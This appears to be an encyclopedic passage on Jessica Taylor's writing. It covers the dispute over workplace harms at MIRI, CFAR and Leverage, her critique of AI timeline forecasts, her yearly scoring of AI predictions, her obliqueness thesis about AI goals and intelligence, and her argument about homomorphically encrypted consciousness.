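Another commenter argued that the dilemma left out a possibility. People might vary so much in their power to harm others through conversation that it makes some sense to fear 0.01 per cent of them but no sense to fear the rest. If Vassar belonged to that small group, Alexander could consistently fear him while dismissing most such fears. Taylor replied that some mechanism must then explain the variation and would be worth investigating, and that a few people at Leverage might belong to the same group.

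The objection defeats the dilemma in its original form, which Taylor had presented as a simplification. But it gives no reason to put Vassar among the 0.01 per cent and everyone at Leverage outside it. That would take evidence about particular people, and the argument had begun because there was so little of it. A different contrast, made in a further reply, was that Leverage kept its members so busy that they had little time to reflect, while someone who talked with Vassar a few times could go home and think it over.

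### Replies from people who had worked there

Salamon at first wrote that Taylor's post spoke for her. Colleagues protested that this was misleading, because she had told them privately that Leverage was much worse. She agreed that she had given a false impression. She now guessed that a random observer would be at least ten times more horrified by the life of someone on Leverage's psychology team in 2018 and 2019 than by that of a MIRI or CFAR employee. But she thought that CFAR, like the average workplace, did more than a tenth as much damage to people's basic capacities as Leverage had. One commenter found this extreme and asked for evidence.

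One of those colleagues had originally called Leverage an order of magnitude worse. He later changed this to "substantially worse", because a multiple means little unless one says what it measures. He still put the gap at tenfold or more in hours of debugging between superiors and subordinates. He thought MIRI's story about itself had been more urgent than Leverage's, because of MIRI's AI timelines. Another staff member listed other differences, saying that CFAR employees signed no agreement to keep quiet and criticised the organisation more often than they praised it, and that workshop helpers had extensive training in avoiding psychological harm.

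The most detailed support for Taylor came from a pseudonymous commenter who described CFAR from the inside. A former employee, who worked there from 2015 to 2018 and ran its main workshops for about two of those years, replied to this account point by point. He could recall fewer than five debugging sessions with junior colleagues, and said he had not pushed for any of them. He said the claim that staff grew apart from their families did not match his experience, and that the claim that leaders controlled people by casting them in stories was false.

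But he found other parts believable. CFAR held sessions of "circling", a group practice that often left people emotionally exposed, and he skipped them for several months until he learned that attendance was part of the job. He thought it credible that junior staff had struggled to keep their thoughts private, and said that his senior position might have protected him from pressures that others felt. He also objected to Taylor's habit of writing "MIRI/CFAR", since he had worked at both and found their cultures extremely different.

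The accounts and replies are testimony from participants, and much of their disagreement could arise without anyone misremembering, since working conditions may have differed considerably by year and rank. The replies give good reason to doubt that Taylor's picture held for most employees, but they are much weaker evidence that she was wrong about her own treatment. Salamon supported her most on debugging, where Salamon had little to gain by agreeing.

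Others were angry about the timing. Aella thought the comparison trivialized what Curzi had been through and drew attention away from Leverage just as people were starting to talk about it. Another commenter counted more than three times as many comments under Taylor's post as under Curzi's. Salamon acknowledged this drawback, having heard from people who had meant to write about Leverage but got distracted.

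### Occupational Infohazards

Taylor's post had more than 200 points before Alexander commented. By the time she published a follow-up in December, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), her original post had fallen to 61 and his comment had 382. She took this to mean that readers felt he had discredited her. The votes show how LessWrong readers received the argument, but those readers had no way to check most of the claims on either side. With Taylor's agreement, the site used the new post to test a system in which readers voted separately on a comment's value and on whether they agreed with it. One of the organisers said that threads like this tended to go badly under the old system.

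An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread. Taylor's job at MIRI included thinking about AI strategy, including unlikely scenarios in which a future AI causes suffering on an immense scale. She did not think it wrong to consider these scenarios. She thought the greater problem was having to think about them without being able to discuss them freely. MIRI asked staff and donors to accept extraordinary claims about its importance, but withheld the information needed to judge them, on the grounds that this information was an infohazard. It also withheld what they needed to judge whether the information was dangerous.

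Her most striking example is a conversation with Soares, then her boss. She recalled him saying that the pieces needed to build a general AI were probably already available, and that she could work out for herself how they fitted together. She found this absurd because the task was far beyond her. Soares replied that he had not meant that the pieces were probably available, and had not expected either of them to produce a workable design. Taylor thought her reading had been reasonable at the time. Both could be right, since an anxious employee could hear a hint of secret knowledge in a remark meant as a research exercise.

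Taylor and Soares had a similar disagreement over the AI company DeepMind. Taylor had suggested trying to persuade people there to care about alignment, and remembered MIRI's leaders calling this naive. She concluded that they saw other AI developers as opponents who could not be persuaded. Soares said his point had been that persuasion might take too long, but Taylor recalled him saying that it was impossible.

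Much of Taylor's follow-up responds directly to Alexander. She wrote that she had used psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar. Another person had reported that Vassar encouraged her to take fewer drugs, though a third said that Vassar had recommended psychedelics and been turned down. In response to the claim that Vassar's circle steered people away from treatment, Taylor wrote that friends had looked after her at home for a week and then, in contact with Vassar, decided to send her to hospital. She thought many people and books had influenced her state of mind and that Vassar was only a small part of that influence. She mainly blamed the structure of the situation rather than any individual.

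These details count against the stronger versions of Alexander's charge. They cannot establish how much MIRI contributed, because Taylor was reconstructing the causes of her illness four years later, and several possible causes were present at once. She also argued that if MIRI's problems were normal for professional workplaces, then Vassar was right that such places regularly traumatise people, and if they were worse than normal, her complaint stood. This argument assumes that MIRI traumatised her, which was part of the dispute, since Alexander had put the main cause elsewhere.

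Taylor also had to correct the post because she had misread Alexander. She thought he meant that talk of "auras" and "demons" was itself a psychiatric emergency, and had objected at length that treating it as one would let a small community use psychiatry to enforce its own beliefs. Alexander explained that he had meant psychosis, and that such talk might be a symptom of it. Taylor then marked the passages that depended on her misreading.

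Taylor could quote the leaders of MIRI and CFAR to support the general charge that the organizations had been less than open. Salamon had written that she chose what to say in a way that was "more manipulative than I let on", and that she had hoarded information to keep control of CFAR's plans. Soares had recently acknowledged posting "political banalities" on MIRI's blog while Taylor worked there. When she challenged one such statement in 2017, he denied that it was a lie, saying that "excited" could describe the strength of a feeling without implying that the feeling was good. These admissions are better evidence than recollection alone because Salamon and Soares were describing their own conduct, but they concern candour and are not direct evidence about anyone's health.

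### Later uses of the account

During the original discussion in October 2021, Salamon wrote that CFAR was moving towards hourly work and taking more care that nobody spoke for others or drew them into a shared story they had to pretend to believe. A participant in a later discussion remembered CFAR reviewing its past failures but did not recall anyone publishing the results.

The posts continued to circulate outside the original dispute. In March 2023, an EA Forum post about Bloomberg's coverage of abuse in rationalist communities linked to *Occupational Infohazards*, as did two comments on the post. A later press article, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, retells Taylor's story before turning to Bloomberg. It moves directly from her work at MIRI to her breakdown, which suggests that the work caused the breakdown, and it leaves out the dispute over the cause. It also says Yudkowsky hired her,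 although Soares announced her appointment and became her boss.

Benjamin Hoffman used the account for a different purpose in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* (2025). LessWrong's moderators were considering whether to ban a persistent critic, and Hoffman argued that the site had larger failures to examine first. One of his three examples was the AI safety movement's political strategy. He thought the strategy had failed, citing the founding of OpenAI and a half-serious post from April 2022 in which Yudkowsky presented humanity's defeat by AI as all but certain. He connected this failure with the "culture of silencing" that Taylor had complained about, and said that nobody had held a proper public inquiry.

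The site's head administrator replied that he agreed with Hoffman's other two concerns but did not see what they had to do with moderation. He had spent many hundreds of hours on such reviews or on calling for them. Another commenter said that MIRI had become much more willing to criticise AI companies since 2022. Hoffman answered that a change of approach was not enough if nobody had worked out why the old one had seemed sensible. His post shows that Taylor's complaint still mattered to some people on LessWrong four years later, but it does not independently support her account, because he was her friend and had shared many of her criticisms in 2017.

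## Posts on AI forecasts, machine goals and consciousness, 2019 to 2026

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Two years before she described MIRI's secrecy, Taylor attacked one of the beliefs behind it. Her essay "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019) opens with an unnamed AI organisation that expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within about 20 years. The organisation keeps many of its reasons secret, saying they would help others build AGI sooner. When Taylor mentioned this to a colleague, he called it a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

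Taylor argued that several pressures push forecasts towards early dates. One is money. In 2009 Henry Markram, founder of the Human Brain Project, predicted that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project got €1.3 billion from the European Union, and by 2013 many people already considered it a failure. Another is fear of rivals. When Japan began an ambitious AI programme in 1982, American companies formed a research consortium and the Defense Department started its own large programme. Some American computer scientists later admitted privately that colleagues may have exaggerated the Japanese threat to get government funding. Taylor had heard similar talk about DeepMind and China, usually followed by the conclusion that "we" must build AGI first.

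She also thought the field punished its critics. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that existing AI methods were inadequate, colleagues at MIT avoided being seen at lunch with him. In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that a pioneer of deep learning now seemed to share his doubts about it. Other researchers replied that they had known about these limits for years and that Marcus had no solution. Taylor observed that if critics must always offer a solution, every accepted criticism comes with a new reason to think AGI is close.

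Scott Alexander objected that the words "scam" and "lie" suggest fraud, although Taylor had said that most of the people involved were not consciously lying. She answered that Bernie Madoff ran a pyramid scheme regardless of how much he admitted to himself. Alexander also thought someone could write an equally convincing essay about bias in the other direction. Another commenter offered some support for this, writing that several of the best-known AI researchers had said publicly that AGI was far off, and that those who remembered earlier collapses in funding had good reason to sound cautious. Zachary Lipton, a professor whose tweet Taylor had used as an example, wrote that she had taken it slightly out of context and that he was more sceptical about AGI than Marcus was. Taylor added a note to the essay.

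On secrecy, one reader pointed out that openly discussing whether nuclear weapons were possible would once have done real harm. Another suggested, as a compromise, that researchers publish their forecast and say how much of it rested on reasons they would not share. That would have addressed a good part of Taylor's complaint, since outsiders could at least have checked the forecast against what happened.

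Her claim about incentives doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, because people can exaggerate for money and still turn out to be right. She offered almost no argument of her own for the claim about dates and said she had little to add to Marcus, who had written in 2012 that deep learning had no obvious way to perform logical inferences. This part of the essay has held up poorly. By late 2026, deep learning systems were proving conjectures that had been open for decades and often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. One participant in the original discussion returned after six years to say that the people promoting AI, whatever their incentives, had been right about the direction. The 20-year forecast runs until 2039, and Taylor had never said she was certain it was wrong.

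### Keeping score of predictions

Taylor later began testing forecasts more directly, by setting an email reminder for the date when a prediction about AI comes due. At the start of 2024 she published a list of these predictions, arranged by due date, in *2023 in AI predictions*, and she has returned to the exercise every year since.

A reader complained that the first list was full of people who expected AGI soon. Taylor said that long timelines seemed like the default to her, so she didn't remember them. She added several, including the economist Robin Hanson's estimate of "centuries", and asked for long-timeline predictions specific enough to be proved false. The reader replied that some experts gave AGI less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, and that if it did arrive by then, they would be badly wrong and a list without them would miss their mistakes.

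In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor concluded that most of the predictions about 2025 that she checked had overestimated progress. She added that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be the ones who expect striking progress. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which she marked mostly false. She marked correct Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks agreed on for a bet.

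Other verdicts took more judgement. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Taylor called this "false in the relevant sense" because she did not think the number of lines mattered, though someone who counted lines might have reached a different verdict. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems, during 2025. Taylor marked that false too, but forecasts made with 60 per cent confidence should fail four times in ten, so one failure reveals little about the forecaster's judgement.

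Taylor judged her own prediction by the same standard. In 2023 she asked language models for a sequence of 20 words with exactly two places where a word appeared twice in a row and exactly two where a word appeared three times in a row. She predicted that by July 2025 a model might well solve this puzzle, but would probably still fail some similar puzzle that people find easy. She marked the prediction false and said she had underestimated language models, especially those trained to reason at length.

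In the discussion under the first review, she said she had kept seven similar puzzles offline so that nobody could train a model on them. She expected the best model to solve fewer than four of the eight by the end of 2024. If it did better, she said, she might conclude that short-term progress was about 1.6 times as fast as she had thought. Her long-term estimate would change much less, because she expected AGI to need many technologies besides language models. When asked for something harder, she predicted that no AI would finish the video game *Ocarina of Time* by 2033 with under 100 hours of practice on games in the series and no guides.

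Her finding that forecasters expected too much may apply only to some kinds of forecast. On Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, a forecaster who had registered predictions for 2025 found that the predictions had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores but much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. Taylor's lists contain far more claims about what AI will be able to do than about what people will pay for it.

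### The obliqueness thesis

In 2024 Taylor turned to the assumptions behind alignment research. She had published "A case for AI alignment being difficult" on the last day of 2023. Executable philosophy is Yudkowsky's term for philosophy precise enough to use in designing an AI. In September 2024, Taylor called it a "failed totalizing meta-worldview" in the title of a post. Two weeks later, *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) questioned whether an AI's goals and its intelligence are separate.

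The usual view is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant AI might want only to make paperclips. Taylor worked mainly from Yudkowsky's version, in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, because it separates a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong claim is that giving an intelligent agent a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond that of computing how to pursue it. Taylor took the strong claim to mean that the shortest program for such an agent is about as long as a program for its intelligence and a description of its goal combined.

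Taylor drew on remarks by the philosopher Nick Land to formulate the opposite view, which she called the diagonality thesis. It holds that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She rejected both this and strong orthogonality. In her view, agents' values change as they become more intelligent, but they don't all end up with the same ones.

Her first argument starts from the standard model of a rational agent, which assigns a probability to every possibility and a numerical value, called a utility, to every outcome. Real agents cannot do all the calculations this requires. A weak agent's preferences will therefore be inconsistent, and others can exploit it. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a small fee for each swap until it has what it started with, minus the fees. A more intelligent agent will tend to remove such inconsistencies, so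 some patterns of preference go with low intelligence and others with high intelligence.

The second argument is that behaviour alone does not reveal where beliefs end and values begin. The standard agent gives each act *a* the score

Σ P(w) × U(a, w),

where P(w) is the probability of a possible world w, U(a, w) is the value of doing *a* in that world, and the sum runs over all the worlds. Suppose one person thinks the chance of rain is ½. Carrying an umbrella is worth 10 to her if it rains and −4 if it doesn't, so its score is ½ × 10 − ½ × 4 = 3. A second person thinks the chance of rain is ⅔ but cares half as much about everything that happens in the rain. The umbrella's score is then ⅔ × 5 − ⅓ × 4 = 2. Every act gets exactly two-thirds of the score it had for the first person, so the two always choose alike.

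Taylor doubted that values stay fixed, since beliefs change with intelligence and one can trade beliefs against values in this way. She thought this argument weaker than the first, because someone could answer that beliefs have a part that changes with thought and a part that doesn't, and that values resemble the second part.

She replied with logical induction, the method from her MIRI years for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and different logical inductors may settle on different probabilities for them, which counts against diagonality. But each inductor keeps revising these probabilities to fit its other beliefs, and it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable. If an agent's goals were written into such a system, Taylor expected their meaning to shift in the same way, so that nobody could simply pick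 out the fixed part as the agent's values.

Taylor's argument about ontology starts from everyday values. People have cared about food, friendship and acceptance since long before they knew any physics, and applying these values to a universe of quantum fields requires translating them. Taylor knew of no satisfactory way to do this and suspected there was none. In the comments she compared the problem to redrawing a map. If a new theory only adds detail to the old one, every old place keeps its position. But relativity did not line up with the Newtonian physics it replaced, so somebody had to decide how to stretch one to fit the other. She thought this decision was itself a matter of preference.

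Yudkowsky supported orthogonality by imagining aliens who pay people a fortune for every paperclip they make. People could easily work out how to make lots of paperclips, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to as well. Taylor accepted most of this but noted that the example replaces a strange value with a strange belief, and her second argument relies on the same substitution. A smarter person would also revise that belief, perhaps by considering more carefully which aliens keep their promises.

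These arguments count more against strong orthogonality than against the weak claim. One reader answered that for any consistent goal expressed in realistic terms, some path of learning should still lead to an arbitrarily intelligent agent that has it. That would be enough to make the paperclip example worrying. Taylor guessed "very intuitively and roughly" that the angle between intelligence and values was 3 degrees, or almost diagonal, but admitted she couldn't say exactly what the number measured. The reader guessed 60. Taylor's arguments show why the angle might be less than 90 degrees, but they give no particular reason to prefer 3 to 60.

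Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, asked what difference the thesis made in practice. Alignment seemed to him as important as ever if superintelligent AIs could still end up with different values, only some of which were acceptable to people. Yudkowsky had also allowed for changing values in an early proposal, under which an AI would aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

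Taylor disagreed. She now thought it impossible to align a superintelligence with people's existing values, because those values would have to pass through too many changes of ontology. She did not consider the attempt a priority, and she opposed further AI regulation on the margin, though she said she had no full argument for that. She thought people could still have preferences about modest increases in intelligence and try to limit how far their values drifted at each step.

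Dai replied that failing to find a good translution was very weak evidence that none exists. He wanted some trustworthy group to keep humanity's options open in case the distant future could be secured. Taylor answered that attempts to control the whole future, such as communism, had a poor record. She also distrusted any argument for a plan that relied only on nearly infinite stakes. Dai's point about the evidence is still valid. Taylor had given reasons to expect the translation to involve arbitrary choices, but people make arbitrary choices about their values all the time without concluding that they have lost them.

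### Encrypted minds

Taylor's *Homomorphically Encrypted Consciousness and Its Implications* (2025) moves from what minds want to how they relate to physics. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted. In a toy version, someone hides the numbers 3 and 4 by multiplying each by a secret key, 17, to get 51 and 68. A stranger who knows neither the key nor the original numbers can add these to get 119, and the owner divides by 17 to recover the answer, 7. This scheme is trivial to break and handles only addition, but a fully homomorphic scheme can run any program. The computer scientist Craig Gentry described how to build one in his 2009 dissertation, according to IEEE Digital Privacy's *What Is Homomorphic Encryption?*

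The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already asked whether an encrypted simulation of a person would be conscious if somebody lost the key. A LessWrong link post, *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, lists this among the puzzles in a talk he said was only for entertainment. Taylor turned the puzzle into a long argument, roughly as follows.

1. The complete physical state of the universe fixes which minds exist and what they believe.
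2. A digital computer could be conscious, for example by running a detailed simulation of a brain.
3. Encrypting that simulation, with the key kept next to the computer, does not remove the consciousness.
4. Moving the key a centimetre further away makes no difference, and neither does repeating this until the key is a light-year away.
5. Destroying the distant key makes no difference either.
6. So there could be a conscious mind whose thoughts nobody could work out from the physical facts in any reasonable time.

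For the third step, Taylor imagined a company that runs simulated workers in encrypted form so that they do the work without experiencing it. The decrypted results might include papers about consciousness, and she found it hard to believe that nothing had been conscious while producing them. The fifth step relies on locality, the principle that distant events cannot affect something instantly. If destroying a key a light-year away switched off a mind, it would not change anything the computer did.

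The conclusion also depends on the encryption being secure even against quantum computers, which nobody has proved. The past must be inaccessible too, since somebody who knew the whole history of the universe could look up how the key was made. Taylor agreed this last requirement was somewhat suspect, but thought a mind should depend on the distant past only through traces that still exist.

As in her 2020 account of agents that cannot predict themselves in time, a limit on computation carries much of the philosophical weight. The encrypted mind knows what it is experiencing. An observer who knew every physical fact about the present could not find this out with any feasible amount of computing. Taylor saw three possible explanations:

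- The mind's experience cannot be worked out efficiently even from the whole of reality.
- Reality has more computing power than physics does, as it might if the universe were a simulation on a more powerful machine.
- Reality contains more information than physics does, perhaps because high-level facts exist in their own right and not just as patterns of particles.

She found the first explanation the least intuitive and thought the second had the fewest conceptual problems. If either the second or the third is correct, then strict physicalism, the view that physics covers everything real, is false. She tentatively accepted that one of those two was correct.

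The main objection in the comments is that something can be hard to calculate from physics and still be entirely physical. One reader gave the example of a rainbow, where the state of the air and light determines what an observer sees, even if nobody could efficiently calculate the exact appearance from the position of every particle. Few people would conclude that rainbows go beyond physics. The reader thought the argument, if it worked, would also apply to weather, living things and economies.

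Taylor replied that these cases are probably much easier than breaking a code. Turbulence is hard to predict, but one can read its present shape fairly directly from the present positions of the particles. She said a rainbow would raise the same puzzle if it turned out to be as hard to extract as an encrypted mind. She accepted that the physical state fixes the mental one, but objected that reductionists throw away high-level facts on the assumption that they can always recover them later. In the encrypted case, they can't do so in any feasible time.

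That answers the charge that rainbows and encrypted minds are alike, but not the deeper objection. She already accepts in her first step that physics fixes every mental fact. To conclude that physicalism is false, she needs the further principle that whatever a mind experiences must be efficiently computable from what is real. When another commenter asked why efficiency mattered so much, she appealed to the idea that simpler and faster explanations are more likely to be true. She reasoned that if some process produces her experiences, the computation ought to be happening somewhere. A physicalist can reply that it is happening in the encrypted computer, and that only outsiders who want to read the result have to do the extra work.
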